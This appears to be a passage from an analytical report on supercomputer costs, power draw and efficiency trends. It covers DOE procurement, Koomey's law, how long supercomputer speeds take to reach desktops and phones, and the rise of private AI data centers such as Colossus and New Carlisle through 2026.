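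In 2012 the department formed CORAL, the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, because all three laboratories needed new machines at about the same time and buying together would be simpler. Its second joint tender, in 2018, led to Frontier and El Capitan. The contracts could be worth up to $1.8 billion in total, according to Physics Today's *DOE steps further toward exascale computing* (2018). The department's Office of Science, which funds civilian research, shared the cost with its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons.

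Once a laboratory signs a contract, the price is much harder to change than the machine. Summit's budget was fixed four years before delivery. Prices for memory and graphics chips then rose, but Summit's manufacturers couldn't charge more. The Next Platform reported that Summit's expected power draw grew from 10 to 15 megawatts, partly because its peak speed grew from a planned minimum of 150 petaflops to 207. Its listed 10.1 megawatts is the draw during Linpack. A fixed price can also lead a manufacturer to withdraw. IBM withdrew from building Blue Waters, a supercomputer for the University of Illinois, because it would have cost $1.5 billion. The university bought a Cray for $188 million instead.

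Oak Ridge's four leading machines arrived at intervals of three to six years, roughly in line with the often-cited five-year replacement cycle, but other laboratories have kept machines much longer. NCAR used its Cray-1A for almost 12 years. ASCI Red ran for about nine, and new chips raised its speed from 1.6 to 3.1 teraflops partway through, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. Upgrades can be good value. *Red Storm Case Study* reports that Sandia tripled the speed of ASCI Red's successor for $15 million, a sixth of the original price.

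The department has recently tried another way of paying. It described two planned machines, Solstice at Argonne and Discovery at Oak Ridge, as public-private partnerships. The Next Platform guessed that the two would cost $10 billion together, more than the Office of Science's 2025 budget of $8.24 billion, and inferred that the government would rent part of their capacity. The guess is very uncertain, since its article also mentions a report that Discovery might cost only $500 million.

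### Power at constant spending

Price-performance is computing performance per dollar of hardware, so a machine's performance is the money spent multiplied by price-performance. Power is performance divided by energy efficiency. Combining the two gives

power = spending × price-performance / energy efficiency

Dividing the equation for a new machine by the one for its predecessor gives the growth factors:

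growth of power = growth of spending × growth of price-performance / growth of efficiency

At constant spending, the first factor is 1, so power changes by the growth in price-performance divided by the growth in energy efficiency. The same money buys a machine that draws more power if price-performance grows faster than energy efficiency, and less power if it grows more slowly.

Suppose $100 million buys a 100-petaflop machine that draws 10 megawatts. A few years later, each dollar buys eight times as much computing and each watt supports five times as much. The same $100 million then buys an 800-petaflop machine that draws 10 × 8/5 = 16 megawatts. If efficiency had improved tenfold instead, the new machine would draw 8 megawatts.

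Price-performance divided by efficiency is watts per dollar, because the FLOP/s cancel. Under Dennard scaling, a square millimeter of chip drew the same power in every generation. If it also cost the same, watts per dollar stayed constant, and so did total power at constant spending. When voltage and clock speed stopped changing, power per square millimeter rose by up to 40 percent with each generation, and so did the power drawn by the chips that a fixed budget could buy.

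Higher chip prices, by contrast, reduce the power a machine draws, because a laboratory with a fixed budget can afford fewer chips. The Next Platform notes that demand for AI has raised the price of graphics chips.

The equation is true by definition, but past machines can show whether a change in power came from the hardware or from a larger budget.

### The formula applied to past machines

The table gives growth factors for five changes, with prices adjusted for inflation where the machines are years apart. It uses peak speeds for the Cray-1 and ASCI Red, Linpack speeds for later machines, and arithmetic timings for the IBM computers.

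| Change | Spending | Price-performance | Efficiency | Power at constant spending | Actual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 709 to 7090 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 29 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| IBM 709 to Stretch | 3.8 | 16 | 80 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Cray-1 to ASCI Red | 2.3 | 4,800 | 1,500 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Jaguar to Summit | 1.0–1.2 | 73–88 | 59 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.4 |
| Summit to Frontier | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

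The IBM 7090 is the clearest case of power falling while spending stayed nearly constant. Transistors improved energy efficiency far more than price-performance, so spending the price of a 709 on the new hardware would have cut power draw from 134 kilowatts to about 25. The actual 7090 cost slightly more than a 709 and drew 28 kilowatts.

Stretch drew almost the same watts per dollar as the 7090, but it cost almost four times as much, so it drew nearly as much power as a 709. The power draw of leading machines therefore stayed level after the change to transistors only because the largest buyers spent much more. With a fixed budget, it would have fallen by about 80 percent.

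Microprocessors increased the power drawn per dollar spent, because mass-market sales made each processor cheaper without reducing its electricity use. At constant real spending, power would have tripled from the Cray-1 to ASCI Red. Spending also more than doubled, so power rose about sevenfold. Circuits and manufacturing also changed over the twenty years between the two machines, so mass-market processors don't account for all of the rise in power per dollar.

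The Earth Simulator and ASCI White are closer in time, built two years apart. The Earth Simulator cost about $500 million and drew 3.2 megawatts, or 6 kilowatts per million dollars. ASCI White, the earlier machine, used microprocessors and drew 24 to 35 kilowatts per million dollars of its contract. The true gap was smaller because the Earth Simulator's price included a building and the development of its processors.

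From Jaguar to Summit, Oak Ridge's real spending changed little, and power rose by 44 percent mainly because performance per dollar improved faster than performance per watt. From Summit to Frontier, power rose mainly because of a larger budget, while watts per dollar fell slightly. If Oak Ridge had spent only as much on Frontier as on Summit, Frontier would have drawn about 9 megawatts instead of 22.7. This estimate assumes that Frontier cost $600 million. If it cost $500 million, the estimate rises to about 11 megawatts, and the larger budget still accounts for nearly all of the increase.

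From the Cray-1 to Frontier, power rose about 200-fold. Spending and watts per dollar each grew about 14-fold, so they contributed about equally. But most of the growth in watts per dollar came before 2018, and most of the recent growth in power came from spending.

AI supercomputers have followed the recent pattern. Pilz and colleagues found that hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year while performance grew by 2.5, which implies that performance per dollar grew by 1.32. Energy efficiency grew by 1.34, so power would have stayed flat if spending had stayed constant.

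### When electricity begins to limit size

The formula so far treats electricity as free. Suppose instead that a laboratory has one budget for the hardware and for several years of electricity. Each megawatt of computer then costs its purchase price plus its lifetime power bill:

power = total budget / (hardware price per megawatt + years of use × yearly electricity cost per megawatt)

Electricity costs about $1 million per megawatt-year, so five years of it adds about $5 million per megawatt. The table shows what a total budget of $500 million would buy at several hardware prices, ignoring cooling.

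| Hardware price per megawatt | Comparable machine | Megawatts, if electricity were free | Megawatts, paying for electricity | Electricity's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 million | ASCI Red | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7% |
| $26 million | Frontier | 19 | 16 | 16% |
| $10 million | The 2010 exascale plan | 50 | 33 | 33% |
| $5 million | Aurora, after Intel's loss | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| $1 million | None | 500 | 83 | 83% |

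Electricity makes little difference to the size of machine a budget can buy when hardware costs as much per megawatt as ASCI Red did. It reduces that size by a third when hardware costs $10 million per megawatt, and by half at $5 million. Machines rarely draw their maximum power all year, so electricity's share of the combined cost of hardware and power is usually lower than these figures imply. At its average demand of 18 megawatts, Frontier would use about $90 million of electricity in five years, or 13 percent of the combined cost.

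Cooling raises electricity's share of the lifetime budget. With the 0.7 megawatts of cooling per megawatt of computing that was typical in 2008, five years of electricity would have cost $8.5 million per megawatt of computing. Jaguar's hardware cost $22 million to $26 million per megawatt, so electricity would have taken about a quarter of its lifetime budget.

Planners had good reason to expect electricity to take a larger share of the cost. Feng and colleagues warned in early 2008 that petaflop machines could need 75 to 100 megawatts with cooling, at a cost of about $100 million a year. Five years at that rate would have cost at least four times as much as Roadrunner itself. Roadrunner reached a petaflop later that year on only 2.3 megawatts.

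Frontier drew roughly as much power as the 2010 exascale plan allowed, but its purchase price was three times the planned amount. Electricity's share of the total cost was therefore about half of what the plan implied.

Money, rather than the power limit, probably determined Frontier's final size. The 2018 tender allowed up to 40 megawatts, and The Next Platform assumed that both machines would reach it. At Frontier's price per megawatt, a 40-megawatt machine would have cost more than $1 billion. Earlier, though, the power limit may have encouraged manufacturers to offer more efficient designs.

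The formula's single budget is also a simplification, because the people choosing a computer don't always pay its electricity bill. Feng and colleagues wrote that supercomputers had long gotten a "free ride" on their institutions' infrastructure. A buyer who doesn't pay for electricity has little reason to give up speed to save power until the building runs out of electrical capacity.

Even if hardware became extremely cheap, the cost of electricity would limit a computer's power draw. At $1 million per megawatt-year, a $500 million budget could buy at most 100 megawatts for five years, even if the computer were free. Near that limit, cheaper hardware would add almost no speed, and a laboratory would need better efficiency, cheaper electricity or a larger budget to get much more computing.

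## How long a given capability takes to reach a desktop or a phone

The machine needed for a fixed amount of computing keeps getting smaller and cheaper. The lag measures how long this takes. It is the number of years between a level of performance first leading the world and its arrival in a stated smaller class of machine, such as a single server, a desktop computer, a phone or the last-place machine on the TOP500:

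lag = year the smaller machine reaches the speed − year the leader first reached it

The Cray-1 appeared in 1976. According to Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*, the first personal computer to match the Cray-1's average score on a set of test programs was a 1994 Pentium. By that measure, desktops took 18 years to catch up.

### What must be the same for both machines

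The lag depends heavily on which measure of the supercomputer's speed one uses. The Cray-1's theoretical peak was 160 megaflops. On the Livermore Loops, 24 fragments of scientific programs, it ran at 1.2 to 82.1 megaflops, with an average of 11.9. Longbottom, who tested supercomputers for the British government, gives its speed on an early version of Linpack as 27 megaflops. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* gives 14 for NCAR's Cray-1 in 1977. The difference may be due to later software that made better use of the machine. A claim that a phone "beats a Cray-1" could therefore mean that it exceeds 12 megaflops or that it exceeds 160.

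Precision matters too. A 2021 laptop in Longbottom's tests reached 326 gigaflops in 32-bit arithmetic and 161 in 64-bit.

Memory limits the size of the problem a computer can solve. The Cray-2 had 2 gigabytes, according to Hackaday. A Linpack problem with n equations needs n² numbers of 8 bytes each, so the Cray-2 could hold about 16,000 equations. A tablet with the same speed and a quarter of the memory could hold about 8,000.

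Software can change the result as much as hardware does. One 800 MHz tablet processor scored 11 megaflops on Longbottom's Linpack test, well below the Cray-1, and the same type of processor later scored 101. *Linpack and BLAS on Wee Archie*, from Edinburgh's supercomputing center, EPCC, reports that the standard mathematical library gave very poor results on two small clusters of Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers for hobbyists. With a better library, the clusters reached 12.8 and 25.1 gigaflops.

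### Koomey's law

A lag is easier to predict if one knows how quickly efficiency improves. In 2011 Jonathan Koomey of Stanford University and three colleagues published a study of electronic computers since ENIAC. For each machine, they divided the number of computations per hour at full speed by the electricity used in that hour:

computations per kilowatt-hour = computations per hour / kilowatt-hours per hour

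This is energy efficiency in different units, since a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. ENIAC's 0.029 additions per second per watt come to about 100,000 additions per kilowatt-hour.

Koomey and his colleagues found that computing efficiency had doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* (Koomey, 2011), progress was faster during the vacuum-tube era and the change to transistors, and slower while computers used discrete transistors. Koomey concluded that the trend did not depend on any one component. Smaller parts and shorter distances between them make a computer both faster and more efficient, whether it uses vacuum tubes or transistors.

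The early data are rough. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) puts ENIAC's speed at "a few hundred calculations per second", while the Army's survey gives 5,000 additions per second. Efficiency doubled about 41 times between 1946 and 2010, so even a tenfold error at the start would change the average doubling time by less than 10 percent.

The rate has since slowed.

| Machines | Period | Years for efficiency to double |
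|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 1946 to about 2010 | 1.57 |
| Computers in general | After 2000 | 2.6 |
| Servers | 2009–2016 | 2.9 |
| Supercomputers | 2009–2019 | 2.1 |
| Most efficient supercomputers | 2008–2023 | 2.29 |
| Most efficient supercomputers | 2023–2026 | About 18 |

The second row comes from a new analysis of the 2011 data. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the original study had not examined the years after 2000 separately, and attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Koomey and Sam Naffziger, of the chipmaker AMD, pointed out in *Electronic Design* that doubling every year and a half multiplies efficiency by 100 in a decade, while doubling every two and a half years multiplies it by only 16.

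They also argued that efficiency at full speed matters less for laptops, which are idle or nearly idle about 98 percent of the time. From 2008 to 2016, AMD's laptop chips doubled their efficiency in typical use every 1.7 years, mostly by drawing less power when lightly used or idle. AMD stood to benefit from that measure, and it is of little use for scientific supercomputers, which run close to full speed.

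The 2.1-year figure for supercomputers comes from Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*. It was the same for the fastest machines, the top tenth and the whole TOP500. The 2.29-year figure comes from *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024), which also found that performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years. The last row reflects the 12 percent gain at the top of the Green500 since 2023.

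Koomey's law may be approaching a limit for present-day chips. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites 0.1 picojoules per operation as a typical estimate of the minimum for CMOS circuits. KAIROS, the most efficient supercomputer, uses about 14 picojoules per 64-bit operation. This 140-fold gap doesn't measure the improvement still available, because KAIROS's figure includes memory and the network, and 64-bit operations need more energy than simple ones.

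If efficiency doubles every T years, a computer of fixed speed can shrink from W₀ watts to W₁ watts in

years = T × log₂(W₀/W₁)

The Cray-1 drew 115 kilowatts and a Raspberry Pi draws about 5 watts, so matching the Cray-1's speed on 5 watts requires 23,000 times its energy efficiency, or 14.5 doublings. If efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, such a computer should have been possible 23 years after the Cray-1, in about 1999. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, the wait would have been 38 years.

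### From the Cray-1, Cray-2 and ASCI Red to consumer devices

| Leader | Smaller machine | Lag, years | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1, 1976 | Desktop computer, 1994 | 18 | Average of the Livermore Loops |
| Cray-1, 1976 | Raspberry Pi, 2012 | At most 36 | Three benchmarks |
| Cray-2, 1985 | iPad 2, 2011 | 26 | Linpack, partly estimated |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | One node of Titan, 2012 | About 15 | Linpack, at 70 percent of ASCI Red's speed |
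| ASCI Red, 1997 | Laptop, 2021 | More than 24 | 64-bit arithmetic, main processor only |

The first Raspberry Pi cost about $70 with its case and power supply. In Longbottom's tests, it was 1.6 times as fast as the Cray-1 on Linpack and 4.6 times as fast on the Livermore Loops. It was almost 16 times as fast on Whetstone, but the Cray-1's score on that benchmark is an estimate. The Pi's processor design dates from 2001, so the technology may have been ready well before anyone sold such a cheap computer. By 2021, a single core of a mid-priced phone was 74 times as fast as the Cray-1 on Linpack.

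Jack Dongarra ran Linpack on an iPad 2 in 2011. His team had tested only one of the tablet's two cores when he estimated that both together would reach 1.5 to 1.65 gigaflops, according to insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011). The Cray-2 cost about $16 million, weighed 5,500 pounds and had a theoretical peak of 1.9 gigaflops with four processors. The University of Tennessee's *Small and Powerful* describes the iPad 2 as being as fast as the four-processor version, but it also describes the world's fastest computer of 1985 as having eight processors. The tablet would have been only about half as fast as an eight-processor machine. It could still have ranked as a supercomputer until 1994, according to Machine Design's *iPad 2*.

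ASCI Red's 1.34 teraflops have been harder to match on a consumer device. The 2021 laptop's 161 gigaflops are about an eighth of that, even though Longbottom's test measures something close to maximum speed and ASCI Red's figure is a Linpack result. The Department of Energy gives a similar figure of about 150 gigaflops for a modern personal computer's processor. The phone reached about 36 gigaflops, and only in 32-bit arithmetic.

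Graphics chips narrow the gap. In 2012, each of Titan's 18,688 nodes paired an ordinary processor with a data-center graphics chip and averaged 0.94 teraflops on Linpack, 70 percent of ASCI Red's speed. Each node drew about 440 watts, no more than a powerful desktop computer. Consumer graphics cards easily exceed a teraflop in 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for games, but most have few 64-bit circuits. Hardware as efficient as KAIROS would need 18 watts to match ASCI Red, which a laptop could supply but a phone could not sustain for long.

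### Roadrunner and the desktop petaflop

Manufacturers now sell desktop computers for AI, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, with an advertised speed of one petaflop. The supercomputer Roadrunner reached a petaflop in 2008, but on the Linpack benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic. The desktop figure is a theoretical peak for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values.

Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying each digit of one by each digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of their length. The circuitry needed to multiply them on a chip grows in roughly the same way, so 64-bit numbers need about 256 times as much as 4-bit numbers. By this crude rule, circuitry that delivers a petaflop in 4-bit arithmetic could deliver about 4 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 1/256 of Roadrunner's speed. A real desktop AI computer may do worse, because its designers have little reason to include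 64-bit circuits.

Electrical power sets a firmer limit. KAIROS, the most efficient system on the June 2026 list from TOP500, delivers 73.28 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, matching Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflops would still take 14 kilowatts. An American wall socket can supply about 1.5 kilowatts continuously, enough for 110 teraflops, so even a desktop computer as efficient as KAIROS would be at least nine times slower than Roadrunner. If efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, the gap would close in about 2034, 26 years after Roadrunner reached that speed. At the pace since 2023, closing it would take more than half a century.

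Roadrunner's speed reached a single cabinet much sooner. Frontier's 74 cabinets ran Linpack at 1.10 exaflops in 2022, or about 15 petaflops each, so the lag was at most 14 years.

Desktops can reach a supercomputer's speed sooner on problems that don't need 64-bit arithmetic throughout. JUPITER Booster, which uses the same type of chip as KAIROS, runs the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP 7.9 times as fast as Linpack. With the same gain, 1.5 kilowatts of this hardware could solve dense equations at about 85 percent of Roadrunner's speed, with 64-bit accuracy. Programs that need 64-bit precision at every step would not get this speedup.

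For an AI program designed for 4-bit numbers, a desktop computer may already be roughly as fast as Roadrunner, about 17 years after Roadrunner. The older machine had no special circuits for 4-bit numbers, so using them would have sped it up far less than it speeds up a new AI chip.

### The lag between first and last place on the TOP500

The TOP500 allows a more consistent comparison because every entry runs the same benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic. The table shows how long it took for the last-place machine on the list to match an earlier leader.

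| Speed to match | First leader to reach it | Last place reached it | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.7 gigaflops | CM-5, June 1993 | About 2001 (estimate) | 8 |
| 1 teraflop | ASCI Red, June 1997 | June 2005 | 8 |
| 35.9 teraflops | Earth Simulator, June 2002 | Soon after November 2010 | About 9 |
| 1 petaflop | Roadrunner, June 2008 | June 2019 | 11 |
| 2.57 petaflops | Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | November 2025 | 15 |

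The CM-5's date is calculated from the speed of last place on the Top500 list, which began at 0.4 gigaflops in June 1993, and from the growth rate Strohmaier and colleagues found, a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. The Earth Simulator's date is approximate because ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputing List Reveals Computing Trends* lists last place at 31.1 teraflops in November 2010, just below the required speed. The dates for Roadrunner and Tianhe-1A come from Saylor Academy and from Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026).

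The lag has almost doubled since 2005 and is still growing. ServerNews reported that the last-place machine in November 2026 ran at 2.857 petaflops, enough to have led the list 16 years earlier. The next leader to match is the K computer, which reached 10.5 petaflops in 2011. Last place has risen by 14 percent a year since November 2020, when TOP500 (2020) put it at 1.32 petaflops. At that rate, it would match the K computer in about 2036, a lag of 25 years.

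If first and last place grow at the same rate, the lag depends on the distance between them and on the rate:

lag = log(first place / last place) / log(yearly growth factor)

In June 1993 the leader was 149 times as fast as the last-place machine, a lag of 7.7 years at a growth rate of 1.91 times a year. In November 2026 the leader was 769 times as fast. The lag has grown because the gap in speed is wider and the last-place machine's speed is growing more slowly.

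Slower progress in hardware explains part of this. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown in the list's performance growth to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. But Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of each processor chip kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year through 2014. The number of chips per machine was growing more slowly, which reduced the performance growth of the last-ranked machine to a factor of 1.55 a year after 2008.

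Owners also replace their machines less often. Until about 2012, some 190 of the 500 systems were new on each list, whereas TOP500 (2026) counted 27 in November. According to TOP500, the last-place machine of June 2005 would have ranked 299th on the previous list, so about 200 machines had dropped off in six months. The last-place machine of June 2026 would have ranked 475th. The performance needed for last place rose by 41 percent between June and November 2005, compared with 7 percent in the same months of 2026.

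The TOP500 lag therefore depends on what institutions buy and choose to list, as well as on what technology allows. KAIROS, for example, is faster than Tianhe-1A was and draws about 1/87 as much power. An organization that wanted Tianhe-1A's speed no longer needed a building like Tianhe-1A's, even though it took 15 years for every machine on the list to match that speed. Companies probably lengthen the lag further by leaving their clusters off the list, since each fast machine added would push a slow one out.

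### Smaller machines for small buyers, larger ones for large buyers

As Koomey described the law to MIT Technology Review, the battery needed "at a fixed computing load" halves every year and a half. That condition suits a phone, a sensor or a scientist with one simulation to run, but leading laboratories have rarely kept their computing load fixed.

Roadrunner needed 2.3 megawatts to reach a petaflop in 2008. The best hardware of 2026 would need 14 kilowatts, a 160-fold drop. Over the same eighteen years, the power draw of the world's fastest machine rose 18-fold, from 2.3 to 42.2 megawatts. If the largest buyers had stopped at a petaflop but the same hardware had still come to market, the power needed for a petaflop would have fallen just as much.

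Data centers worldwide used 56 percent more electricity in 2010 than in 2005, even though the electricity needed for each computation was falling. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) calls the effect of better efficiency on total energy use "largely an economic, and not technical, question".

A short lag is therefore evidence about what small organizations and individuals can obtain, eventually including AI of a fixed ability, but not about how large the biggest machines will be.

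## Private AI clusters overtake government machines

In January 2019 the most powerful known computer for AI was Summit, the US government machine at Oak Ridge, which needed 13 megawatts including cooling. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a private machine that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus had 57 times Summit's theoretical 16-bit speed and needed about 300 megawatts. Over the same period, companies' share of the total performance of known AI supercomputers rose from about 40 to 80 percent. These figures come from Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

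### How Pilz and colleagues gathered the data

The team searched the web automatically for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025. A language model then extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 pages. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which people checked by hand. The team added machines from the TOP500, from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models and from searches in Chinese.

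The dataset has 501 machines from 2019 to 2025, each with AI chips and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its day. The growth rates are based on only the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they began operating.

Owners reported power figures for only 15 percent of the machines. For most of the others, the team calculated peak power:

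power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the computer, such as ordinary processors, storage and the network. Colossus had 200,000 Nvidia chips rated at 700 watts each, so with a PUE of 1.10, the formula gives 313 megawatts. Hardware costs are less certain. The team multiplied list prices by allowances for servers and networking, then subtracted a 15 percent discount. They expected the true cost to be within a factor of three of the result in 90 percent of cases.

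Pilz and colleagues estimate, mainly from manufacturers' chip sales, that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Coverage varies widely, from 43 percent for Meta and 20 percent for Microsoft to less than 4 percent for the AI chips that Google designs for its own use. The largest machines are better represented, including about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs. Government machines are probably overrepresented because governments publish more about them.

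### Do the growth rates fit together?

The table gives yearly growth factors for machines entering the top ten, with 90 percent confidence intervals. The last column is calculated from Summit and Colossus alone.

| Quantity | Top-ten machines, 2019–2025 | 90% interval | Summit to Colossus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 | 1.9 |
| Number of AI chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 | 1.4 |
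| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.4 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 | 1.7 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 | 1.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 | 1.8 |

The top-ten rates are consistent with one another. Multiplying the growth in chips by the growth in performance per chip gives 2.56, close to the measured performance growth of 2.5. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in efficiency gives almost 1.9, which is within the interval around 2.0 for growth in power. The rates also imply that the power needed per chip rose by about 25 percent a year. Summit's site needed 470 watts for each AI chip, and Colossus needed 1,500.

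The trend of 2.5-fold growth a year overstates the gap between the two record-holders, Summit and Colossus. At that rate, Colossus would have been about 285 times as fast as Summit, but it was 57 times as fast. The trend line is fitted to every machine that entered the top ten, and Summit was far ahead of most newcomers in 2019. Pilz and colleagues noticed that several machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above their trend, but could not tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset lacked their rivals. The factor of 2.5 therefore describes growth in the typical new top-ten machine, while the record itself grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

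### When companies took the lead

| Date | Leader | Owner | Exaflops, 16-bit peak | AI chips | Megawatts | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 3.5 | 28,000 | 13 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese government | 6.0 | 108,000 | – | – |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 14.4 | 38,000 | 40 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI cluster | Meta | 24.3 | 25,000 | 40 | $900 million |
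| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 198 | 200,000 | 300 | $7 billion |

Companies took the lead between June 2023, when Frontier still held it, and June 2024. Google may have taken it earlier without appearing in the data, because the dataset includes few of its chips. Meta's cluster was only 1.7 times as fast as Frontier, but Colossus, nine months later, was eight times as fast as Meta's cluster.

The 40-megawatt figure for Frontier is probably too high. For machines on the TOP500, the team usually multiplied the listed power by 1.5 to convert an average to a peak, then added cooling. Rogers put Frontier's peak at 29 megawatts, and cooling adds only about 3 percent. Colossus therefore needed about ten times as much power as Frontier.

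Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of leading public machines by a factor of 1.9. If both rates held, the ratio of company to public performance would double about every two years. According to a separate estimate from Epoch AI, the combined computing power of all private clusters also grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for public ones.

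Private clusters led in 2025 because companies spent more, not because they had better hardware. El Capitan, the fastest public machine, had 22 percent of Colossus's 16-bit performance for about 9 percent of its cost, or about two and a half times the performance per dollar, although the cost of Colossus is uncertain enough to account for the whole difference. National laboratories may also get better prices, as Pilz and colleagues cite a report that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips. El Capitan also did about a third more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than Colossus, even if its listed power draw of 29.7 megawatts is scaled up in the way the team used for other TOP500 machines.

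Pilz and colleagues attribute the spending to a cycle in which better AI attracts users and investment, which pay for more computing. Throughout the period, the companies' largest machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training run required. Besides training, companies need computers for experiments and for serving users, so a big technology company may build dozens of clusters while a government builds a few.

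### AI data centers in 2026

Colossus held the record only until June 2025. The group's successor site, Colossus 2, led in September 2026 with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, which is the capacity available to computing hardware, excluding cooling. By November it had been passed by a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

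The ranking changes if it is based on computing performance instead of power draw. Epoch AI measures performance in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed at the low precisions AI uses.

| Site | Owner | IT power, megawatts | H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
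| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 830 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-most computing capacity, probably because Amazon uses its own chips there instead of Nvidia's newest. Estimation error could also explain part of the difference, since analysts at Epoch AI infer power from chip counts or from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They expect an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

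Growth has been faster since 2024 than in the earlier data. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At these rates, computing grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3. The ratio implies that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found. Efficiency has therefore improved at about the same pace as before, while companies have added electricity faster than before. Two years is a short period for estimating a trend, however.

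Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus and forecast that the leading machine would need 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 gigawatt in June 2027, including cooling. New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt at least seven months before the forecast date, even without counting its cooling. Larger sites are already under construction. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power in 2027, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 in 2028.

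Owners expand these sites in stages, unlike a laboratory that takes delivery of one machine and may keep it for years. The site with the most computing power changed nine times between August 2024 and July 2026, and New Carlisle took the lead four separate times as new buildings opened. Companies owned all the leading sites. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

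A data center in these records is not always a single supercomputer. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, and an owner may divide a site among many users and tasks. The data indicate how much computing a company concentrates in one place, but not how much of it works on one problem.

### Colossus 2 and LineShine

Colossus 2 probably draws 13 to 18 times as much power as LineShine, the leader of the TOP500. Its estimated capacity is 946 megawatts, and AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which would put its draw at 570 to 760 megawatts. LineShine draws an average of 42.2 megawatts while running Linpack. Comparing that average with Colossus 2's full capacity gives a ratio of 22, which overstates the gap. If the capacity estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 would still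 draw about ten times as much as LineShine.

Speed is harder to compare. Colossus 2's roughly one million H100 equivalents imply a theoretical peak of about 2,200 exaflops at 8 bits, about a thousand times the 2.198 exaflops LineShine achieved on Linpack. But that ratio compares 8-bit arithmetic with 64-bit arithmetic, and a calculated maximum with a measured result. The next table shows how much these two differences affect the figures for five machines, using peaks from Pilz and colleagues.

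| Machine | Linpack, exaflops (64-bit) | Low-precision peak, exaflops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 0.44 | 4.3 (8-bit) | 10 |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 14.4 (16-bit) | 11 |
| Summit | 0.15 | 3.5 (16-bit) | 23 |
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 44 (16-bit) | 24 |
| Eagle | 0.56 | 29 (8-bit) | 52 |

No single factor converts a 64-bit result to a low-precision peak, because chips differ in how much circuitry they devote to each precision. Microsoft's Eagle is only 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, which uses 64 bits, but almost seven times as fast at 8 bits. The five ratios average about 24, but using that average would give a peak wrong by more than a factor of two for Fugaku, Frontier and Eagle. Peaks at the same precision are reasonably comparable between machines, though a program may reach a different share of each peak.

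The choice of precision affects trends less than rankings. Pilz and colleagues standardized on 16 bits because 92 percent of the machines they analyzed supported it. Using each chip's speed at its fastest precision among 8, 16 and 32 bits would have made machines of the early 2020s look more useful than they were, since few developers then trained models at 8 bits. It would also have raised the growth rate for leading company machines from 2.7x to 3.0x a year.

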